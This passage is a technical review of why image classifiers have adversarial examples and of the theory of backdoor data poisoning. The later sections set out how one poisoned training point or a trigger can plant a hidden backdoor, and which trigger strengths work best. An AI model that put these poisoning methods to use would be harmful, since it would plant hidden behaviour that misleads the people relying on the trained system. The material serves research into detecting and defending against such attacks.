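Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Training has to separate the classes within that part, but it constrains the boundary much less outside it.

They start with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary passes at a right angle through the midpoint of the line between the two average images. If another flat boundary passes through the same midpoint but is tilted by an angle θ, the distance from each average image to the boundary is multiplied by cos θ. At 60° the distance is halved, and at 85° it falls to 9% of its original value.

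Leaning usually costs accuracy. But if the boundary leans along a direction in which the images do not vary at all, every score is multiplied by the same positive number, so no label changes. If the images vary a little in that direction, a few labels change. Tanay and Griffin worked out an example with normally distributed data whose variance in one direction was a millionth of its variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed only 0.2% of the labels. By the cosine rule, the same tilt brings the average images more than six times closer to the boundary. They called this mechanism boundary tilting. (Some backdoor triggers use low-variance directions too, such as a corner pixel that is dark in every clean digit.)

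Overfitting is one reason training might produce such a boundary. Tanay and Griffin returned to the half-noise problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, the SVM's boundary leaned by about 3°. Without it, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and leaned by about 87°. The perturbations that fooled this linear classifier were then barely visible and had the same noisy texture as those that fool deep networks.

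On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in steps increased the angle from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate angles, so the most extreme tilts in that series reduced accuracy somewhat. Rescaling each pixel before training gave an angle of about 86° with a test error of 1.2%, less than half that of the SVMs in the enlargement experiment. After another standard rescaling, called whitening, test error was 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a label. Unlike most networks, that classifier was also sensitive to random noise.

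Boundary tilting is better seen as adding to the linear explanation than as replacing it. An attack on a linear model needs the weights to be large compared with the scores of real images, and boundary tilting explains how training can make them so. Tanay and Griffin guessed that overfitting causes a non-linear version of the same problem in deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers.

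### Curved losses and the FGSM gap

If real networks are nearly linear around an image, FGSM should do almost as much harm as PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, ran both attacks on a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. At ε = 4/255, its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. FGSM's single gradient step was therefore enough to make the network misclassify most images, but over a third were misclassified only under PGD's longer search. By this measure, near-linearity explains much of the network's vulnerability but leaves a large part unexplained.

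They then trained the network for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples. This made it more robust, raising accuracy to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The small gap between the two attacks suggests that the network had also become more linear. To check this, they measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the input moves. A ReLU network's scores have no curvature at almost every point, so they compared gradients a small distance apart to measure bending on a larger scale. The extra training had sharply reduced the curvature. They concluded that linear behaviour near the data helps robustness, contrary to the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

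Their theorem explains how curvature and slope combine. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient at the image, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image and the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest successful perturbation has length

(‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1).

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the distance is 0.5 when ν = 4 and approaches 1 as ν approaches zero, so removing the curvature doubles it. With no curvature, the formula reduces to c/‖g‖, and halving the gradient would double the distance again. Reducing curvature therefore helps, but the protection an image gets from a perfectly linear loss still depends on the slope of that loss.

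To test whether lower curvature was only a side effect of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a method they called CURE, which trains networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. The penalty alone produced most of the benefit of adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 36.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training.

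Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, reached a similar result with a more direct measure. For each image they searched the allowed perturbations for the one at which the gradient's prediction of the loss is most wrong, and recorded the size of that error:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss can therefore change by at most |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. Qin and colleagues then trained networks to keep both γ and the gradient term small. Under their strongest attack at ε = 8/255, one of these networks had 51.1% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet, a network trained with their method had 47% accuracy under attack at ε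 = 4/255.

### A linear score can have a curved loss

These results seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues partly because the two concern different quantities. The calculation for linear models is about the *score*, while the curvature and γ experiments measured the *loss*. A model's loss can curve sharply even when its score is exactly linear.

Suppose a logistic regression gives an image a score of 5 in favour of the correct class. Its loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, and the slope of the loss at that point is close to zero. An attacker who lowers the score by 10 raises the loss to about 5, while the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.07. This model is extremely non-linear by the γ measure, with an error of about 4.9, even though its score is a linear function of the image.

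A linear loss, by contrast, almost guarantees robustness when the model already classifies an image confidently and correctly. The reason is that a loss cannot be negative. If a step of δ would raise the loss steeply, then in a linear loss the opposite step, −δ, would lower it just as steeply and take it below zero. Written out with the definition of γ,

0 ≤ L(x − δ) ≤ L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) + γ,

so δ·∇ₓL(x) can be at most L(x) + γ, and the loss after the attack can be at most 2L(x) + 2γ. The label stays correct as long as the loss is below 0.69, the point at which the correct class has a probability of one half. Qin and colleagues also noted that γ limits the gradient term under reasonable assumptions. A penalty on curvature thus tends to reduce the slope too, and the CURE experiment cannot credit its success to straightness alone.

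The gap between FGSM and PGD is a fairer test because a two-class linear model would have no gap, whatever the shape of its loss. The ordinary ResNet-18 clearly fails this test, though only in part.

### When a network escapes by becoming non-linear

Training against FGSM sometimes produces a network that is far from linear near the data, which shows what happens when the near-linearity disappears. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with single-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD. When the FGSM step started from the clean image, the network had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When it started from a random point within ε of the clean image, accuracy under PGD was 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised this to 46.06%. With a step of 2ε, accuracy under PGD was zero again. They named this failure catastrophic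 overfitting. Their abstract describes random-start training as being as effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates the result, since PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in their experiments.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the random start helped by giving the network more varied perturbations to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the allowed region, where each pixel changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not the reason. A random start mainly makes the average perturbation shorter, and the gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255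 did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%.

They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. During FGSM training, it stayed high until about the 23rd epoch, then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before the fall, the PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

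| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 4/255 | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| The same network after training on adversarial examples | 4/255 | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| FGSM training before the collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 8/255 | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| FGSM training after the collapse | 8/255 | 86.7% | 0.0% |

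In the last row, the network no longer responds linearly and FGSM hardly works against it, but PGD still defeats it completely. Training has made the gradient at each image misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and it makes a network look robust when tested only with weak attacks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. After the collapse, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified fine noise, so small random changes switched many ReLU units on. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a single responsible filter in deep networks, but GradAlign, their penalty that keeps the gradients aligned, did prevent the collapse there. *SORA* (2026) still lists catastrophic overfitting as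 a known limitation of FGSM training.

The results in the table rule out a simple link between linearity and vulnerability. A network with small gradients can respond almost linearly and still resist most attacks, while a highly non-linear network may fail against all of the stronger ones. Vulnerability depends on how far the loss can rise anywhere within the perturbation budget. A small gradient at the image itself does not guarantee robustness, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warned, because the slope may increase a short distance away. In the linear explanation, "too linear" therefore has to mean "too steep in a consistent direction".

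### Networks with random weights

The linear explanation works best for untrained networks. For a random linear function of n inputs, the typical size of the output is ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, because a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any given input x. A step of length r along w changes the output by r‖w‖. An attacker can therefore reverse the output's sign with a step of about ‖x‖/√n, which is 1.8% of the length of x for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 photograph.

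Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that in two-layer ReLU networks with random weights, one gradient step that is small compared with the input is very likely to reverse the sign of the output, unless the hidden layer is exponentially wide. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, subject to conditions on their widths. They did so by showing that such networks are very close to linear around a typical input, so near-linearity does explain the vulnerability of these networks.

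Results on gradient alignment fit these proofs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide, randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer, and measured 0.85 in a ResNet-18 before training. But training can almost eliminate alignment, as the drop to 0.05 showed. The proofs therefore establish that networks start out vulnerable because they are nearly linear, but not that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

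### Errors that are rare but close

A different explanation needs no assumption about the model. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues asked how far an average input can be from the nearest mistake if the model makes any mistakes. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on.

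A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so these adversarial examples belonged to the inner sphere's class. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie only outside the data. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because the network was trained on so many fresh points.

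Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Errors are furthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. With n = 500, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

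Networks of very different designs came close to this limit, including a "quadratic" network whose hidden units squared their inputs. With a million training points, the quadratic network made no errors on random test points but still had adversarial examples, so on this problem a non-linear design did not prevent them. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had none.

The result does not carry over well to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than geometry requires. When Gilmer and colleagues instead placed the errors along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, only 0.01% of the digits were wrong, but the average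 distance fell to 0.084, as boundary tilting would predict. For MNIST at least, the distance depends more on where training puts the errors than on how many there are.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggested that adversarial examples may come from features in ordinary datasets rather than from a defect in the model. As Barati and colleagues summarise the account, these features are useful but non-robust. They correlate with the correct label on natural images, but a small adversarial perturbation weakens or reverses the correlation. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such features whether or not a person can see them.

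Ilyas and colleagues separated robust from non-robust features in the training images. Networks trained on images without the non-robust features were harder to attack but less accurate. If adversarial examples came only from overfitting to noise, removing the non-robust features should not have lowered accuracy on new images. The drop in accuracy therefore supports the view that at least some of these features are real patterns.

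This account fits the scaling calculation, in which a difference of 0.01 per pixel, spread over 3,072 independent pixels, identifies the class almost 99% of the time but disappears under a perturbation of 8/255. That difference is a non-robust feature in this sense, and the model that uses it is linear. The linear explanation describes how the attacker adds up many small changes, and the account of Ilyas and colleagues gives a reason why a trained model would respond to them. Their account may also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns. It does not establish how much of a given network's vulnerability comes from real patterns and how much from badly placed boundaries.

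Barati and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the way classifiers converge as training data increase. A classifier may become correct at almost every point while its largest error shrinks much more slowly, and an attacker looks for the largest error. They demonstrated this with polynomials in one dimension, so this mechanism does not require high dimension either. They acknowledged that it does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between different network designs.

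### More features than dimensions

The most recent explanation concerns how networks represent features internally. A layer with n units can represent at most n features in directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that, which works because most features are absent from most inputs. The directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

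Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an attacker could use it. Suppose that the direction of a target feature has a small dot product cᵢ with each of many other features. If the attacker activates each of those features by an amount aᵢ, the reading for the target feature rises by

a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₘcₘ.

On natural inputs, few of these features are active at once, and learned biases suppress the small amount of interference between them. An attacker can choose the signs of a perturbation so that all the interference terms add up. The resulting false activations become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further interference. The sum of these terms has the same form as w·δ in the linear model, with overlapping features in place of pixels. Superposition could therefore be a reason why networks have so many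 small weights for an attacker to exploit. If so, it would extend the linear explanation rather than be an alternative to it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in synthetic settings where they could control the amount of superposition. They found that superposition was enough to create vulnerability, and that the perturbations found by PGD lined up with the best perturbations calculated from the interference. They also found that models trained on similar data developed similar interference patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They present superposition as a complement to existing explanations, whereas Gorton and Lewis argue that it may be a primary cause.

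The evidence from deep networks is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, notes that this evidence consists of correlations between the profile of an attack on the input and the interference measured at the network's final layer. These correlations become stronger when the network has to pass its features through a narrower layer. One estimate of the number of features per dimension has a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, and adversarial training lowers this estimate. But adversarial training also changes the slope and curvature of the loss, so its effect cannot isolate superposition as the cause.

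A stronger test would remove only the overlap and keep the network's width and number of features fixed, but this is impossible because more features than dimensions cannot all be at right angles. The synthetic control that the review describes changes the width relative to the number of classes, and a wider network may differ in other ways too. Goodfellow and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they tried to remove linearity without making their networks hard to train.

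## What can be proved about backdoors in linear models and simple networks

In a linear model with weights w, adding δ to an input shifts the score by w·δ, whether δ is an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor trigger. The attack works when this shift exceeds the input's margin.

Both attackers make w·δ large. The test-time attacker chooses δ to fit the fixed weights w, while the poisoner chooses the trigger δ first and then adds training data so that training fits w to it.

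This reversal makes the number of inputs less important. It matters so much in the linear explanation because a test-time attacker with a small max-norm budget has to add up tiny contributions from many pixels. A poisoner can instead put the whole trigger in one pixel and let training raise that pixel's weight.

Once training has fitted the weights w to a trigger, a test-time attacker who can make any change up to the trigger's length can shift the score at least as far as the trigger does, because the trigger is one of those changes.

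### One poisoned point

Ridge regression fits labels of +1 and −1 by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights w. Suppose no clean image has a component along some unit vector u. On MNIST, u could be a corner pixel that is dark in every clean digit. The attacker adds one training point, αu, with label +1, where α is the strength of the training trigger.

Let v be the weight along u. The errors on clean images do not depend on v, so the only terms in the loss that contain it are

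(αv − 1)² + λv².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = α / (α² + λ).

The poison does not change any of the other weights or the score of any clean image. A trigger of strength β at test time shifts the score by βv. The table uses λ = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Training strength α | Score of the poisoned point | Shift from the test trigger | New score of an image that scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
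| 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Of these four attacks, only the one with α = 0.32 changes the label of an image that scored −1. The strongest training trigger produces the weakest attack, even though the model's fit to the poisoned point is one of the best. An attacker who checked only whether the model had learned the poison would therefore make a poor choice of trigger strength.

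The decline occurs because the poisoned point's label is 1, so training raises its score from 0 toward 1 and no further. If the point lies three units out along u, a slope of about one third is enough, and a test trigger of length 1 then raises the score by only about a third. With a very weak training trigger, the model would need a steep slope to fit the point, which the penalty prevents. The best training trigger strength is α = √λ, which gives a slope of 1/(2√λ).

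### Why stronger training triggers can backfire

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this peak also occurs in a much more realistic linear setting. The clean data come from two bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance (how much the points vary in each direction). The attacker adds αu to some of the negative-class training points and changes their labels to +1. The number of inputs and the number of training examples grow together in a fixed ratio, which suits image data because the two numbers are often similar there.

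For squared error, the average weight along the trigger approaches

aα / (b + cα²),

where a, b and c do not depend on α. The ridge example has the same form, with a = c = 1 and b = λ. The weight rises until α = √(b/c) and then falls towards zero. For other convex losses, including the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues proved that the weight also peaks at a finite strength. With the logistic loss it eventually falls at least as fast as log(α)/α, because a poisoned point that the model already classifies with great confidence hardly affects training.

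These theorems require the trigger to be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, even after the covariance rescales the space. Random directions in high dimensions usually satisfy this condition. The theorems also fix the test trigger and let the training trigger vary, as when an attacker can add any pattern to the training images but can use only a small sticker at test time.

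The same theory predicts that a stronger training trigger improves accuracy on clean data. With α = 0, the poisoned images are just images with wrong labels, and training on them weakens the useful weights along μ. As α grows, the model can fit the false labels using the trigger, with less effect on the other weights. With unlimited data, weaker weights along μ would not affect accuracy, because they would shrink the scores without changing their signs. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors that add noise to the scores, so stronger useful weights improve accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 inputs and about 9,600 training images, Flynn and colleagues calculated that such errors caused about 20% of the variance in the scores.

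They also trained ResNet-18 networks on the same two classes, with a trigger on 5% of the training set and 25 runs at each trigger strength. The test trigger brightened a 2 × 2 corner patch by about 0.14 of the brightness range. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate rose, peaked and fell, while clean accuracy increased. The theorems do not cover ResNet-18, so their agreement with these results is experimental evidence that the effect extends beyond linear models.

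### One poisoned point without access to the data

In the ridge example, the attacker knew of an unused direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned point in a *random* direction can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker doesn't see the training examples but knows how many there are, the length R of the longest, the range of the model's scores (from −B to B) and the learning method.

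Their linear classifier minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

The second term, the hinge loss, penalises every training point whose margin is below 1. The attacker adds a point p of length r with the label +1. At the minimum, w equals C times the sum of yx over the penalised points. (Points with a margin of exactly 1 may count in part.) Suppose that p scored less than 1 and so was penalised. It would then contribute Cr² to its own score. Each of the N clean points could reduce that score by at most CτRr, where τ is the largest cosine of the angle between p and any clean point. The score of p would therefore be at least

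Cr² − CNτRr.

This is greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption, whenever

r > ½( NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C) ).

So a long enough poisoned point must have a score of at least 1. At test time the attacker adds B·p to an input. This raises the score by at least B, and no clean score is below −B, so the model assigns the attacker's label to every input with the trigger.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean point, which keeps τ small. Similarly, random noise fails as a test-time attack because it is nearly perpendicular to the weights. A direction that is useless for attacking a trained model can therefore work well as a trigger planted during training.

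With 1,000 training images of 784 pixels, however, τ has to be about 0.16 for a random direction to satisfy the bound with 99% probability. The guarantee then requires a poisoned point roughly 160 times as long as the longest clean image. If the attacker knows an unused direction, τ is zero and the condition reduces to r > 1/√C.

Much shorter poisoned points worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and ReLU networks on seven datasets. In the classification tasks, one poisoned point was enough to make the trigger work on every test input. On three of the datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. But the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length, far beyond any usual budget for an adversarial perturbation.

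Such long triggers weaken the comparison with adversarial examples. In a linear model without a constant term, the absolute value of a score is at most ‖w‖R. A test-time attacker can therefore reverse any prediction by moving the input slightly more than R along the weight vector, without poisoning the training data. The advantage of a longer planted trigger is that the attacker does not need to know the weights.

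The theorem sets only a minimum strength, but it is also compatible with the finding that stronger training triggers can backfire, because the two results use different test triggers. Peinemann and colleagues use a multiple B of the poisoned point itself, so the test trigger grows with the poison. In an unused direction, the hinge loss gives a weight of Cr up to r = 1/√C and 1/r beyond it, so the weight again peaks. The test trigger has length Br, so the product of weight and length rises to B and stays there. With a test trigger of fixed length, the product would decline beyond r = 1/√C in the same model.

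### From one layer to several

For ReLU networks, Peinemann and colleagues proved a similar result under stronger conditions. The network must have no constant terms, and training must follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. Each layer must be very wide, and its weights must stay within a limited distance of their random starting values. The layers then roughly preserve the angles between inputs, so a poisoned point that starts out nearly perpendicular to the clean data stays distinct from the clean data in later layers. If the point's norm is large enough, the network eventually learns its label.

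The proof that the trigger works at test time relies on scaling. In a ReLU network F without constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For a trigger βp,

F(x + βp) = β · F(p + x/β).

As β grows, x/β shrinks, and the right-hand side depends more and more on the poisoned point alone. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance near p and F(p) is at least 1 − φ, a trigger strength of LR/(1 − φ) is enough to make the output positive, provided that p + x/β stays in the region where the limit L holds. Because the trigger works by overwhelming the image, the theorem does not explain how a small patch could change the label of a photograph that remains clearly visible. Real pixel values also cannot grow without limit.

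### Room that clean data leave unused

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a backdoor is possible. They required the trigger to leave an input's true label unchanged, so a stop sign with a sticker must still be a stop sign. The usual definition of an adversarial example has the same requirement.

Manoj and Blum's answer uses a quantity they called memorisation capacity, which is defined for a correct classifier and a family of models that the learner can choose from. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on natural data with probability 1. They proved that the attacker can succeed in their setting if the capacity, counted over the sets that permitted triggers can produce, is at least one, and that no such backdoor exists if it is zero. A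 capacity of k allows k different triggers at once.

For linear classifiers, this capacity comes from directions that natural data don't use. If inputs have n values but all natural data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, the capacity is at least n − k. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels in a set of digit images were always dark, there would be room for at least 100 independent triggers.

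If the data instead fill a solid convex region and the true boundary passes through the origin, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, because any movement of the boundary changes the labels of some natural inputs. Flexible models can have spare capacity even on such data. Manoj and Blum considered points spread evenly along a line and a classifier whose label can switch a limited number of times. Two spare switches are enough to give a single point the opposite label, and that point has zero probability of appearing in the data.

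This impossibility result is compatible with the one-poison theorem, which does not require an unused direction, because it excludes attacks that the one-poison theorem permits. Peinemann and colleagues allow a small loss of accuracy on clean data and do not restrict what the trigger does to the true label. Manoj and Blum do not allow that loss, and they do restrict the trigger's effect on the true label.

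They also need more than one poisoned example. The required number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε here is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and it increases with the complexity of the model family. It does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can become arbitrarily small as the training set grows. The number is larger partly because their learner may return any classifier that makes no training errors, so the proof has to cover the least favourable one. The penalty in the one-poison theorem restricts the choice of classifier much more.

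Another of their results links short triggers to steep weights. Suppose a model must score every training example on the correct side by at least 1, and the trigger is no longer than γ, the widest margin any linear classifier achieves on the clean data. The trigger must raise an image's score from −1 or lower to +1 or higher, an increase of at least 2. The weights therefore need a length of at least 2/γ, twice what the clean data require. A learner that limits the weights' length to 1/γ cannot fit a training set with enough poison, and this failure is a sign that something is wrong. Planting a short trigger in a linear model therefore makes the score steep, which a test-time attacker also needs.

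### An adversarial search on a poisoned model

If training has fitted the weights to a trigger, an adversarial search on the finished model should reveal the trigger. Guo, Li and Liu (2021) proved a version of this for linear models in *AEVA*, their paper on detecting backdoors. They considered a model trained with squared error on clean images and images with a patch, and searched for a perturbation that moves an input towards the target label. As the number of patched training images goes to infinity, the share of the perturbation outside the patch goes to zero.

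The proof has two steps. First, the gradient of a linear model's loss with respect to the input is always a multiple of the weight vector w, so a gradient search that starts from a zero perturbation can only move along w. Second, as the number of patched images grows, the weights outside the patch shrink towards zero, because patched images with varied content all have the same label.

In this limit, the weights outside the patch vanish and the model can no longer classify clean images, whereas a successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact. The ridge example is more realistic. Suppose the weights fitted to the clean data have a total length of 0.5. The trigger direction then accounts for 91% of the squared length of the perturbation when α = 0.32, but only 30% when α = 3. So the search can reveal the trigger in a working model, but only if the weight along the trigger is larger than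 the combined length of the other weights.

The result of the search also depends on how it measures the size of a perturbation. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so its perturbation would not single out the patch even if the weights there were very large. Guo and colleagues' method instead penalises the sum of the absolute changes, although their proof omits this penalty. In a linear model, the penalty would favour the trigger, because changing only the pixel with the largest weight shifts the score by a given amount with the smallest total change.

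They extended the lemma to kernel regression, a non-linear method that predicts a label by averaging the labels of similar training examples. In this case, the perturbation outside the patch goes to zero only on average over inputs, so individual perturbations can still change pixels there as long as the changes cancel out across images.

The effect was partial in deep networks. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 backdoor patch that worked on 99.87% of images. They computed 1,000 perturbations, scaled each to the same total size and recorded its largest single value as a measure of how concentrated it was. About 47% of the values for the backdoored label fell within the range for clean labels.

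### Directions that serve both attacks

In the theory of Flynn and colleagues, the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion for normally distributed data. Low-variance directions also appear in boundary tilting, the account of adversarial examples in which weights can grow along such directions with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the four papers behind these theorems claims that the same directions serve both attacks, though the overlap might suggest it. Manoj and Blum left open whether memorisation capacity helps to explain test-time attacks, but they cite a proof that, when many users train a model jointly, the existence of adversarial examples implies that backdoors on rare inputs also exist.

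Extending the ridge example supports a limited form of the claim. Let S be the sum of the squared components of the clean training images along u, and let c be the sum of those components, each multiplied by its image's label. If the components along u are uncorrelated with those in other directions, the weight along u becomes

v = (c + α) / (S + α² + λ).

The clean data contribute c and the poisoner contributes α. Even if the component along u is unrelated to the label, c will rarely be exactly zero in a finite training set, and its typical size is √S. Without any poison, fitting this chance correlation therefore typically gives a weight of √S/(S + λ), the same weight that one deliberately poisoned point of strength √S would produce in an unused direction.

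With 1,000 clean images and λ = 0.1, the formula gives these weights:

| Standard deviation of clean images along u | Typical weight without poison | Largest weight from one poisoned point, if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Only a poisoner can exploit a direction u along which the clean data doesn't vary at all, because the penalty keeps the weight on u at zero unless the training data is poisoned. If the clean data varies slightly along u, a test-time attacker can exploit it too. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the accidental weight typically changes a clean image's score by 0.016, which almost never affects its label, but a test-time attacker who moves an image by 1 along u changes its score by 1.58.

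A stronger penalty hinders both attackers. In that same direction, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 lowers the accidental weight to 0.03 and the largest weight from one poisoned point to 0.16. The poisoner can compensate with about 50 copies of the poisoned point, but the test-time attacker does not have that option.

This is an inference from ridge regression, and it concerns directions in pixel space. A deep network might have low-variance directions in its internal activations that don't correspond to any fixed direction in the image.

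### What the proofs leave out

The biggest gap in these results is that they leave out learned features. In a linear model, the inputs are fixed and training only sets the weight each one receives. A deep network also learns what to compute from the pixels, so training on poisoned data can create a trigger detector that the network did not have before. The theorem for ReLU networks limits how far the weights can move from their random starting values. Peinemann and colleagues consider it most relevant to very wide networks, whose features barely change during training, but deep networks in practice are often useful because their features do change.

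The sharpest formulas also assume that the attacker adds the trigger to the input. A bright pixel in a corner that is always dark meets this assumption, because replacing the pixel and adding to it have the same effect. A sticker on a traffic sign instead makes the change m ⊗ (p − x), so the shift in a linear score becomes

w·(m ⊗ p) − w·(m ⊗ x).

Only the first term is the same for every image. Guo and colleagues' lemma allows for patches of this kind, and Manoj and Blum's capacity theorem covers any transformation that preserves the true label, but neither gives the size of the shift in a working network. A name that triggers a backdoor in a text classifier, or a trigger that bends the image, has no single δ to put into the formula.

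Finally, the proofs simplify training. The results for linear models assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss, and Manoj and Blum assume that it fits every poisoned label. Ordinary training uses small random batches, often shifts or flips the images, and stops before reaching a minimum. The experiments of Flynn and colleagues and of Peinemann and colleagues suggest that some of the predictions still hold under ordinary training. But testing whether a network responds to its trigger through one nearly constant direction requires measuring its internal activations, because success rates alone cannot show this.

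## Measurements inside backdoored networks

A deep network would respond to a trigger much as a linear model does if the trigger caused nearly the same change in the network's activations on every image. Several groups have looked for signs of this in the gradients, neurons and features of backdoored networks, mostly using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10.

### An easy task that networks learn early

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 14 backdoor attacks and 12 defences to find out why each defence fails against some attacks. They first tracked how quickly networks learn a backdoor. After 10 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a BadNets-style patch, a network had a clean accuracy of 71% but already gave the target label to every triggered image. Its clean accuracy rose to 94% by epoch 100. All 13 attacks in this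 comparison had a success rate of at least 93% at epoch 10.

Adversarial vulnerability has a different history. Networks with random weights already have it, whereas a backdoor exists only once training has taught it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100 more. The trigger still worked every time. To explain this, they approximated the network's output as a linear function of its weights. Let θ_b be the weights after the network has learned the backdoor and θ_c the weights after the clean training. For a triggered image x_b,

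f(x_b, θ_c) ≈ f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇_θ f(x_b, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b).

If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient, the last term is zero and the response to the trigger doesn't change. The paper calls this property orthogonality.

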